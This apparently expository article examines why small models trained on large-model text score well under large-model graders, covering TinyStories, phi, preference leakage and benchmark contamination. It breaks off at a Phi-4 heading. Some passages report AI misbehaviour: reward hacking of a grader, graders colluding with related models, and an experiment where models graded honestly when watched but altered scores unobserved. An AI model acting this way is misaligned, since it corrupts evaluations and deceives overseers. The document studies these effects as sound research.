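# When small specialized models beat large ones under a large-model grader

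## Student, teacher and grader, and three explanations of a high score

Developers of small language models often use a large model to write the training text, then use the same model or a close relative to grade the small model's answers. Small models graded this way sometimes outscore models many times their size. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained small models on children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then had GPT-4 grade the small models' story endings out of ten. One of their models, with fewer than 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 9.34 for consistency with the story's beginning. GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 774 million parameters, scored 6.04.

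The result is puzzling because larger models usually produce better text, and the GPT-2 models in the same test did improve with size. A model roughly a tenth as large as GPT-2-large should have scored well below it. GPT-4 was also not an independent grader, since it had helped write the stories the small model was trained on. The small model may really finish stories better, or it may have picked up a style that GPT-4 scores highly.

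### How the three roles fit together

The student is the small model that is trained and then tested. The teacher is the model that writes the student's training text, and the grader is the model that marks its answers. Many papers call the teacher a generator and the grader a judge. Training text written by a model rather than people is called synthetic data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the weak point of this arrangement, which is that a grader related to the teacher may reward features that the student inherited from the teacher and that have little to do with quality.

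A teacher can produce data in several ways, which Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, compared under controlled conditions. It can invent new questions with answers from a few examples, answer a large set of existing questions, or rewrite existing questions and answers to improve them. Six teachers each wrote 10,000 examples per setting, and the same student, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 8 billion parameters, trained on each set separately. Kim and colleagues then measured how far each set carried the student from its raw state towards the version that Meta itself had finished for users:

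gap recovered = (trained student − raw student) ÷ (Meta's version − raw student) × 100

The strongest models did not always make the best teachers. With newly invented coding problems, data from the small finished Llama-3.1-8B recovered 55.7 percent of the gap, compared with 23.4 percent for data from Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A student's performance therefore depends heavily on how well its training data suit the task, so a small student's high score may reflect real ability.

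Most students in this literature learn by supervised fine-tuning. Training shows the student a question with the teacher's answer and adjusts its parameters to make each successive token of that answer (a word or piece of a word) more probable. Preference optimization instead uses pairs of answers with a verdict on which is better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. If the teacher supplies only the verdicts, the student learns from its judgments but not its prose. Li and colleagues found far more favouritism after supervised fine-tuning than after preference optimization, which fits the idea that students pick up the teacher's style by copying its prose.

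In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, and a grader or an automatic test gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If a model grader supplies the reward, the student trains directly on that grader's scores and can learn to raise them without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Scores and win rates

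In single-answer scoring, the grader sees one answer and gives it marks. Eldan and Li presented each text to GPT-4 as a student's exercise and asked for a written assessment, then separate marks for grammar, creativity and consistency. Other prompts contain a rubric, a longer list of criteria that the grader goes through one by one.

In a paired comparison, the grader receives one question and two answers, and returns a verdict of A, B or tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, usually counting a tie as half a win, so 48 wins and 12 ties in 100 comparisons give 54 percent. A win rate means little unless the rival is named. Because the rates are zero-sum, undeserved favour to one model lowers the other's rate.

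The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to ask the grader twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. Soumik's five graders showed almost no preference for the first of two identical answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that the winner changed with the order in 55.4 percent of pairs. Turning those pairs into ties cancels the effect of order but also discards any real preference the grader had.

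### How teacher and grader can be related

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the teacher and the grader can be related. They can be the same model, so the preferences that shaped the training text also shape the marks. One can inherit from the other, either as a further-trained version of it or by training on text it wrote. Or they can belong to the same family, meaning models from one developer with a common architecture and much the same training data, as when GPT-4o writes the data and GPT-4-turbo marks the answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the favouritism was strongest for the same model, nearly as strong under inheritance, and much weaker within a family, especially between different generations.

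A similar bias appears among models that handle images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 tends to favour its successors, which reused large parts of its training procedure.

Graders do not always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders from the Gemma and Llama families gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher than other graders did, but a Qwen grader gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in any of three families after subtracting human ratings of the same answers.

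Outsiders often cannot tell whether a student and its grader are related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material but does not name those models. Relatedness complicates even careful comparisons. Kim and colleagues scored their students on general instructions using AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where, as Li and colleagues point out, researchers commonly use GPT-4 both to write data and to grade. When the teachers answered existing questions, GPT-4o's data recovered 30.3 percent of the gap on these benchmarks, compared with 12.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Relatedness may explain some of that lead, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o's data also beat Claude's in mathematics, where responses are scored against known answers.

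### Capability, shared style or collusion

The most favourable explanation of a high score is that the student is really capable within a narrow domain. Eldan and Li suspected that the variety of web text overwhelms small models, which must store facts from every field while still learning to write coherent sentences. They therefore restricted the stories to words that a child of three or four would understand. If their reasoning is right, the student's limited capacity goes into grammar and plot, it does finish such stories better than GPT-2-large, and any competent examiner would agree. Its weakness would show when someone asked for something other than a children's story.

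A second possible explanation is that the student and grader share stylistic priors, which are built-in expectations about the tone, layout and sentence rhythm of a good answer. The student picks up the teacher's expectations from the training text, and a related grader already has them. This explanation does not require the grader to identify whose text it is reading.

Part of this can be measured as predictability. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability the grader assigned to each answer, and found that tokens in text from the grader's own family were about twice as probable as tokens in other families' text. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the estimated family preference by 61 percent, though they present this figure as descriptive, not as proof of cause. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models are less uncertain about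 the next token when processing their own text than other models' text. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

Graders from different model families share some preferences. Soumik gave graders pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold type. On a sample that people also judged, four of the five graders chose markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the two human annotators, who chose it 57 percent of the time on average. A student that learned its teacher's formatting habits could therefore also get a higher score from an unrelated developer's grader.

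The remaining explanation is collusion. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines collusion between language models broadly, as unauthorized or undisclosed cooperation for improper benefit. In the narrower sense that applies to grading, the grader recognises from some sign that a related model wrote the text, and deliberately raises the mark for that reason. The student need not do anything. A grader that gives its student's prose high marks because the layout is familiar is not colluding, even if the resulting error is just as large.

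Whether a grader favours its relatives unintentionally or on purpose affects how the error can be corrected. Unintended bias should show up in an audit much as it does in ordinary use, so a researcher can measure it and subtract it. A grader that favours its relatives on purpose might mark fairly during the audit. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Berkeley-led experiment in which models sometimes graded other models accurately when they believed people were watching and altered the scores when they did not. The experiment shows that deliberate favouring can occur in a staged setting, but it is no evidence that such favouring explains any student's benchmark score.

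Anthropic uses "collude" more loosely, warning in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a Claude grader could collude with another Claude model "intentionally or accidentally". In Anthropic's test, the grader marks a record of an AI agent's behaviour, sometimes bad behaviour, after being told that either Claude or another developer's model produced it. Only the stated author changes, so style cannot explain a difference in marks. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were less than 0.2 points more lenient on a ten-point scale when told that Claude was the author, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured a bias of 0.1 points. These biases are small compared with the gap of more than three points between Eldan and Li's student and GPT-2-large, and favouring a label does not prove intent.

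Without a label, a colluding grader would have to recognise its student from the text alone. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a passage. The models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, where guessing gives 10 percent. Li and colleagues likewise found that graders recognised their own students about as well as chance. A small classifier trained for the purpose sorted the answers of three students with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the text carried marks of its origin that the graders could not report.

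The wider evidence is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which some models recognised their own output above chance. In one of them, better recognition came with stronger self-preference. Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025, and later models may recognise their own output better.

The three explanations lead to different expectations about the student's lead over the larger model:

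| Check | Capability in a narrow domain | Shared style | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated grader takes over | Lead holds | Lead shrinks, except for tastes common to most graders | Lead shrinks or vanishes |
| People or automatic tests check the answers | Lead holds | Lead shrinks with people, vanishes with tests | Lead vanishes |
| Someone rewrites the style and keeps the content | Little change | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks if the rewriting hides the author |
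| The task leaves the training domain | Lead collapses | Part of the lead survives, since the style goes along | Lead survives while the grader can recognise the student |
| The grader tries to recognise its student | No prediction | Chance-level guesses are enough | Better than chance, unless the grader hides it or has a label |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A student may be better than its rival and also get extra credit for its style, in which case a new grader would reduce its lead without erasing it.

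### Which larger model

Whether a small model beats a larger one depends a good deal on which larger model is chosen, including how old it is. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) examined open models released since 2023 and estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark performance halves about every three months. On this trend, a new model would match a year-old model sixteen times its size, even without a grader biased in its favor.

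The trend did not hold for factual knowledge in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tested 100 open-weight models. If it had, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year, but they gained nothing. A recent small student may therefore beat an old large model on reasoning and still lose to it on obscure facts.

Training for the task matters as much as age. GPT-2-large was trained on general web pages, not on Eldan and Li's stories. It did not stop on its own, so they cut off its endings where it began to repeat itself. Their own models had learned to finish a story properly. A GPT-2-large fine-tuned on the same stories would have been a better test of what size contributes. The only larger model in the comparison that could already write such stories was GPT-4, which outscored every student on every mark, though it was grading its own work.

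## TinyStories: million-parameter storytellers graded by GPT-4

In 2023, models of about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2-small and the open model GPT-Neo, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words, even after long training on web text. Eldan and Li, both at Microsoft Research, suspected that the variety of web text was the cause. To test this, they needed training text that had grammar, plot and a little reasoning but covered very little of the world. OpenAI's models could generate as much of this text as the researchers needed.

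### Writing the stories

A model given the same request for a children's story many times writes much the same story each time, even at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random each word choice is). Eldan and Li therefore randomized the request. They collected about 1,500 basic words and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each request named a random word of each kind and a random set of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a moral or a bad ending. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to use "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" in a story with a bad ending. It wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder shakes the house and the roof falls in.

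Eldan and Li trained the small models only on these stories, and most took less than a day to train on a single graphics processor. They also made a variant of the dataset, TinyStories-Instruct, in which instructions precede each story: words to include, a sentence to include, a list of features or a short plot summary.

### Marking the endings

For the test, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, most of which break off mid-sentence. Each model wrote ten endings per opening at temperature 1. GPT-4 had to write an assessment, give the three marks, check whether the broken sentence continued properly, and guess the age of the supposed pupil. A model's score is the average over all its endings.

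A student model with 28 million parameters continued the story of Lily from the words "There was a loud". In the continuation, the family runs out into the storm, shelters under a tree and ends up safe and warm at home. GPT-4 gave it 8 for grammar and 7 each for creativity and consistency, and estimated the writer's age at 10 to 12. Its main criticism was that the ending neglected Lily's decorations, a criticism of content rather than style.

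The table gives the scores for three student models, each with eight layers (successive stages of processing). Hidden size is the number of values a model uses to represent each token.

| Model | Creativity | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, hidden size 64 | 4.68 | 6.14 | 4.45 |
| Student, hidden size 256 | 6.54 | 7.72 | 8.02 |
| Student, hidden size 768 | 7.02 | 8.62 | 9.34 |
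| GPT-2-small (125 million parameters) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2-large (774 million) | 4.30 | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.21 | 8.75 | 9.93 |

The smallest of these students, with about a million parameters, scored slightly higher than GPT-2-small on every criterion. The student with hidden size 256 and fewer than 10 million parameters scored well above GPT-2-large. These sizes slightly understate the parameter counts of the released models. Bakshi (2025), in *TinyScale Lab Update*, notes that the models named 1M, 8M and 28M have 3.7, 19.7 and 52 million parameters, probably because the files include the full vocabulary, while Eldan and Li used only its 10,000 most common tokens. Even by that count, GPT-2-large is about fifteen times the size of the 28M model.

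GPT-4 gave its own endings only 8.75 for grammar, although it seldom makes a grammatical mistake in a children's story. The grammar score evidently reflects something besides errors.

### Is the lead over GPT-2 real?

Eldan and Li also compared a 28-million-parameter student with GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Both models continued a story in which Tom serves Jane some soup, she tastes it and makes a face, and the text stops at "The soup is". GPT2-XL continued with "too old", had Tom scold Jane, and ended with "I like my soup old and fresh!" The student continued with "very bitter", then had Tom apologise and find Jane some bread and cheese. The student's ending clearly follows better from the opening, even without a grade from GPT-4. But this is a single example, and Eldan and Li published no grades for GPT2-XL.

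The openings all belonged to the students' own genre, in which GPT-2 lacked practice. Given an opening about a sad talking pumpkin, GPT2-XL drifted into what reads like a sports interview. This shows a failure to stay in the genre more than an inability to write English. Eldan and Li report no scores from human raters or from another developer's model, which could have offset GPT-4's tie to the training stories.

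The students' evaluation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts stories held back from training, counts in their favour. It fell from 2.08 at hidden size 64 to 1.18 at hidden size 768, while GPT-4's marks rose, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4's grading. But the same teachers wrote both the held-back stories and the training stories, so a student lowers its loss by imitating their style as well as their content more closely. The loss could therefore have fallen this way whether the larger students were more capable or only better at copying style.

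The scores of shallow models are better evidence that GPT-4's grades reflect more than familiar prose. At hidden size 768, cutting the model from eight layers to one lowered the grammar score by 1.3 points, consistency by 2.1 and instruction-following by 2.6. All these models were trained on prose from the same teacher models, so if the grades depended only on familiarity, instruction-following would probably not have fallen twice as much as grammar. The pattern makes sense if one-layer models lose track of what came earlier in the text and GPT-4's grades reflect that.

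Eldan and Li then tried two dozen short prompts with answers that a reader can check, and judged the results themselves. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog. Her mother says no, and the prompt ends "so instead she asked". The 28-million-parameter student continued with "her dad for a cat". In GPT2-XL's continuation, Lily asked her dad, who produced a Chihuahua. A 33-million-parameter student with four layers correctly completed prompts about whether cows can fly and what language people speak in France. Smaller students did not get both right, and one with 8.3 million parameters wrote that a mother confirmed that cows fly. GPT2-XL got France right, but Eldan and Li judged it worse than some of their students on facts, reasoning and keeping track of the story. This test is the closest their work comes to an independent check, but it is small, and the prompts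 again read like lines from a children's book.

A student could also have scored well by repeating stories from its training data. To test for that, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories after roughly the first 40 percent, had the students finish them, and compared each new ending with the original:

overlap = word pairs in the new ending that also occur in the original ÷ all word pairs in the new ending

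The overlap was low for most endings, and most sequences of four or five words in the students' text did not appear in the training data. Another test used training data with no examples that combined a plot summary with a list of required words. A 33-million-parameter student could still follow both instructions at once, at least in the story printed in the paper.

These checks make copying an unlikely explanation, but Eldan and Li say they could not rule out what they call complex template matching, in which a student fills a stock plot with new details. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) consider the TinyStories dataset formulaic and report that 59 percent of its stories contain the words "Once upon a time". If GPT-4 gives high grades to the stock plots that models in its family write, a student that has learned those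 plots will score well without having invented anything.

The style explanation casts the most doubt on the creativity scores. Creativity has no correct answer to check against, so the score depends on GPT-4's taste, and much the same taste shaped the training stories. The consistency scores are safer because a reader can check a story's ending against its opening, and consistency is also where the best student had its widest lead over GPT-2-large, at 3.3 points. The students' small size may add to the risk, since Li and colleagues later found more preference leakage in smaller students. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt even the grammar scores, which look like the most objective of the three.

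### The same grader with other students and languages

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, trained a deliberately simple model with 162 million parameters on TinyStories. It predicts each token from a weighted sum over the previous 64 tokens and has no attention, which ordinary language models use to relate distant words. GPT-4 graded its text alongside text from two of the models Eldan and Li released, and LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, counted how many passages had no errors.

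| Model | Grammar mark from GPT-4 | Passages without errors in LanguageTool |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 33M | 8.0 | 62% |
| Student, 1M | 6.9 | 59% |
| Linear model | 6.3 | 64% |

GPT-4 ranked the linear model last for grammar, while the LanguageTool checker ranked it first. The checker's percentages rest on about 250 passages per model, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. LanguageTool also passes sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, as when the linear model has a girl hear a noise and adds that it "was a nearby tree". GPT-4 probably gave lower grammar marks for such nonsense. If so, the mark is a reasonable measure of how well a passage reads, but a poor measure of grammar alone.

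Malach's linear model also scored below both students on creativity, consistency and plot, so training on GPT-4's prose does not guarantee a high mark. Its 6.2 for creativity still seems generous, since its sentences barely connect with one another. However, marks from different set-ups are not directly comparable. Eldan and Li's 1M student got 6.7 for creativity in Malach's test and 4.68 in theirs. Malach used a lower temperature, stopped the text after 64 tokens and had GPT-4 write the openings. The linear model's 6.2 therefore does not show that it outperforms GPT-2-large, which got 4.30.

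In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, using OpenAI models at nearly every stage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training stories, and GPT-4o graded the small models trained on them. GPT-4o had also graded the models considered for writing the stories, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. A Hindi model with 54 million parameters scored 8.16 overall, while large models scored between 9.0 and 9.5. Patil and colleagues conclude that their largest models reach about 90 percent of GPT-4o's performance.

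One sample from Patil and colleagues makes GPT-4o's assessment of the small models hard to accept. They print a Hindi story by a student of about 5 million parameters next to one by GPT-4o, both about a boy and his toy. The student's story repeats the word for "toy" about twenty times, and towards the end a toy is making the toys of the boy's toy more beautiful. GPT-4o found a similar narrative structure, simple language and a positive resolution in both stories. Students of this size averaged almost 8 out of 10 for fluency. The sample may be unrepresentative, but Patil and colleagues had no human raters who could have shown that, and they list this as a limitation.

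Patil and colleagues also trained a 54-million-parameter Hindi student on machine translations of the English TinyStories, and it scored only 6.39. They blame unnatural grammar and foreign names in the translations. The student's higher evaluation loss supports this explanation, since noisy text is harder to predict. But the translations also lacked GPT-4o-mini's Hindi style, and with GPT-4o as the only grader, we can't tell how much of the 1.8-point difference came from that.

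### What the small vocabulary contributed

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, asked whether the childish language contributed to the students' success. They repeated Eldan and Li's procedure with Meta's Llama 3.1 as the teacher. Then they asked it for stories for college-educated readers, with words such as "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". They trained separate students, ranging from 262,000 to 33 million parameters, on each kind of story and on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

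Models trained on the adult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on the children's stories, and became coherent sooner. Models trained on web text struggled. Because the models were alike and only the training text differed, this experiment supplies part of the control missing from Eldan and Li's comparison with GPT-2. The grader was again a language model, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had first checked that its scores ranked known strong and weak models as expected.

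Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured how easy a dataset was to learn by dividing the coherence of a student's text by the coherence of its training text. This ratio had little to do with reading difficulty, but it was higher for datasets with fewer distinct n-grams (short sequences of tokens). Stories that a model writes from a template repeat many of the same sequences, so a small student has less to learn. These results fit Eldan and Li's suspicion that web text is too varied for small models, but suggest that the training text doesn't need to be limited to a three-year-old's vocabulary. Finke and colleagues designed their SimpleStories dataset to be more varied than TinyStories, yet students learned from it more efficiently, which complicates this explanation a little.

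The students were also coherent only within their training domain, and one that wrote good stories of the kind it was trained on became incoherent when it had to continue other text. This is better explained by a real but narrow ability than by a style shared with the grader.

### Tests of language outside the stories

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, no more than a child hears. For their entry, *BERTtime Stories*, Theodoropoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) trained student models on 5 million to 100 million words of TinyStories and gave them tests with known answers. One test, BLiMP, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in a point of grammar. Guessing gives 50 percent. The students' accuracy rose from 55.5 percent with 5 million words to 64.8 percent with 100 million.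 Eldan and Li's released model, trained on 373 million words, also reached 64.8 percent. On EWoK, a similar test of basic knowledge about the world, every student scored between 51 and 54 percent.

These are poor results for models that GPT-4 gave grammar marks of around 8. The students' stories may still be grammatical, since many of BLiMP's constructions are probably rare in stories for small children. But the results show that GPT-4's mark, which measures grammar in simple stories, is a bad guide to knowledge of English in general.

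To grade the stories, Theodoropoulos and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is unrelated to the teachers, because it suited their budget better. They concluded that students trained on less than 100 million words write high-quality endings, comparable to those of students trained on the full dataset. So the favorable ratings of these students do not come from GPT-4 alone. However, the study compared students trained on different amounts of text and did not repeat the comparison with GPT-2.

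They then mixed TinyStories with new endings by their own students and with ordinary BabyLM text, and used the mixture to train a different kind of model, one that learns by filling in missing words. The synthetic stories occasionally brought a modest gain, but overall they made the model slightly worse at understanding language. Similarly, *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models* reports that Llama-type models trained on BabyLM text beat those trained on TinyStories in tests of formal grammar and did about equally well in tests of language use.

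### How often graders agree with readers

None of these experiments measured whether a strong model judges fiction as people do. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in answer to prompts. In each pair, readers had given one story clearly more upvotes. Fein and colleagues only used pairs in which the winner was posted later, so extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs for length because longer stories had tended to win.

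Of the general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers most often, in 73 percent of pairs. GPT-4.1 agreed in 70 percent and the small Llama-3.1-8B in 58 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Small models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 further pairs reached 78 percent. When one of these trained graders had to write out its reasons before its verdict, agreement dropped to 72 percent. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 comment before grading, which evidently does not always improve judgments about fiction.

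The 70 percent measures agreement with Reddit upvotes, not GPT-4's accuracy on TinyStories. Upvotes also reward jokes and well-known authors, so even an excellent critic would miss some pairs. The losing stories were seldom ungrammatical or incoherent, but they tended to be dry or confusing, while the winners often had a twist or a good punchline. Fein and colleagues were therefore testing something close to Eldan and Li's creativity mark. It is much easier to spot the contradiction in GPT2-XL's story, where the soup is both old and fresh, and a grader that struggles with Reddit fiction could still catch it reliably.

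A smaller experiment of theirs is more troubling for TinyStories, because models wrote everything that GPT-4 marked there. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote many stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained graders picked the best and the worst. The 46 people who compared these extremes agreed with the grader only 56.4 percent of the time. A grader can therefore agree fairly well with readers about human fiction but hardly at all about model-written fiction. GPT-4's creativity marks, on which the best students lead GPT-2-large by almost 3 points, have never been tested this way.

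GPT-4's scores would deserve even less trust if the models had been trained on them. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small story model learned from a grader's scores by reinforcement learning. Its highest-scoring story was about a story, and appealed directly to the grader by describing a "great story". Eldan and Li's models learned only from the stories themselves, so reward hacking of this kind cannot explain their scores.

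## Phi: small coding and mathematics models checked by tests

Code is easier to mark than fiction because a computer can run it and compare the output with the right answer. OpenAI's models wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's phi models, a series of small language models that began in 2023. GPT-4 graded some of the phi models' results and automatic tests checked others, which allows a comparison that TinyStories did not. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first model, phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python programs. Eldan and Li are among the paper's authors.

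### Textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5

Gunasekar and colleagues thought ordinary code from the web was poor material for learning to program. Many files only set options, depend on other files or bury their logic in badly documented functions. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples and trained a small classifier on those ratings, which selected about 6 billion tokens from a collection of more than 35 billion.

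GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 880,000 exercises with solutions. The researchers varied the topics and audiences of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises to avoid repetition, much as Eldan and Li had varied the words in their stories. Training on the web code and textbooks produced phi-1-base, and fine-tuning that model on the exercises produced phi-1. GPT-3.5 is thus the teacher, and GPT-4 is a related grader because it belongs to the same family. Its ratings also influenced which web code the researchers chose.

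### Test results and GPT-4's grades

In HumanEval, an OpenAI benchmark of 164 problems, a model gets a function's name and a description of what it should do. The model writes the code, and a program tests it on inputs with known outputs. MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, works the same way.

HumanEval and MBPP score code by running tests, so a language model's preferences cannot affect the results. With one attempt per problem, phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of HumanEval and 55.5 percent of MBPP. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6 and 52.7 percent, and Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion, solved 35.9 and 47 percent. Phi-1 also scored slightly higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5, which solved 47 percent, even though Gunasekar and colleagues had noticed many errors in the training text that GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1.

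Phi-1's training data might still have contained similar problems. A separate team, with no access to the exercises or the finished model, therefore wrote 50 deliberately unusual ones. One requires a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares the entries at even positions, drops those below a threshold and removes duplicates. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short assessment of each solution and mark it out of ten, rather than writing tests. The table gives these marks as percentages.

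| Model | Parameters | New problems, graded by GPT-4 | HumanEval, checked by running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono | 350 million | 19% | 13% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 38% | 29% |
| Replit | 2.7 billion | 37% | 22% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 51% | 34% |
| phi-1-base | 1.3 billion | 37% | 29% |
| phi-1-small | 350 million | 45% | 45% |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 52% | 51% |

The table only partly supports Gunasekar and colleagues' claims that both measures give the same ranking and that phi-1 again scores significantly higher than StarCoder. Phi-1 comes first on both measures, but StarCoder overtakes phi-1-small, and phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrinks from 17 points to one. Each of the 50 problems is marked out of ten, so one point is five marks out of 500.

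Bias in GPT-4's grading cannot be the only reason phi-1 ranks first, because it also ranks first on the tests, and by a much wider margin. But the two columns use different problems, so comparing them can't show whether GPT-4 scored phi-1 too high. StarCoder might have come first on the 50 new problems if someone had graded the answers by running the code.

In the table, the models that never saw the exercises, including phi-1-base, also scored 6 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval, probably because GPT-4 gave partial credit for code that was nearly right. The two models fine-tuned on the exercises gained almost nothing. Perhaps the exercises had prepared them for HumanEval in particular, and they lost that advantage on the more unusual problems.

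### Exercises that resemble the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, get into the training data. Synthetic data can cause it even if nobody copies a test. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so GPT-3.5 could have learned its problems and reproduced similar ones when asked for exercises. Running the code doesn't reveal contamination, because a student model trained on a problem will pass its tests.

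The usual check for test problems in training data looks for long sequences of words that occur in both. Gunasekar and colleagues found four HumanEval problems that shared 13 consecutive words with a training exercise, and all four matches were coincidences. This check misses reworded problems, so they also compared the code itself. One measure compared the numerical representations that another model produced for each program, and the other counted the edits needed to turn one program's grammatical structure into the other's. They then removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, at four levels of strictness, and retrained phi-1 each time.

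After the strictest filtering removed 354,000 exercises, the retrained phi-1 solved 45.1 percent of HumanEval. StarCoder solved 41.5 percent with a prompt that improved its results. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain phi-1's performance.

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder looks less impressive when the HumanEval problems are split by whether they resemble phi-1's exercises. At the mildest level, 71 problems had a close match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 58 of these and StarCoder 41. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder 27, so the original model's entire lead came from problems that resembled its exercises. After retraining, phi-1 solved two or three more unmatched problems than StarCoder at three of the levels, and two fewer at the strictest.

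A model that equals another twelve times its size on unfamiliar problems is still very capable for its size. The matched problems may also have been easier, since StarCoder did better on them too without having seen the exercises. But practice on similar problems probably explains much of the 17-point gap on HumanEval.

Phi-1 learned more than a stock of solutions, since fine-tuning on the exercises also improved its use of Pygame and Tkinter, two programming libraries that the exercises did not contain. But small changes to a prompt could make it fail. It could write a neural network with three layers but failed when asked for four, unless the prompt began with the line "import torch". Grammatical mistakes in a prompt also made its code much worse.

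### New arithmetic questions

Later phi models went beyond code. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 programmed about as well as phi-1 and matched models such as Llama2-7B and Vicuna-13B on most tests of language and common sense. Many of these tests were public, which left the same doubt about whether the model had been trained on the test questions or ones like them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI tested this doubt on GSM8k, a public benchmark of school arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new questions without help from any language model. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old questions and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared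 with 20 percent for guessing. Fourteen other people, rewarded according to how many problems they solved in 15 minutes, solved slightly more of the new questions than the old ones. A model's lower score on the new set is therefore unlikely to mean that the questions were harder.

| Model | GSM8k (public) | GSM1k (new) |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% |
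| Phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |

The phi models lost a few points on the new questions, and this sometimes changed which model came first. Phi-2 beat Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size, on the public questions but lost to it on the new ones. Phi-3-mini's small lead over GPT-3.5-turbo disappeared. But phi-2 solved half of the new questions and Phi-3-medium stayed 10 points ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo, results that memorisation can't produce.

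Synthetic data may not be the main cause of the losses, since Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 6.2 points, as much as phi-2. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to lose more on the new questions. This suggests partial memorisation, but the correlation was only 0.36. They point out that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training data that resemble it or by keeping the version that scores best on it.

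### Phi-4 and its teacher

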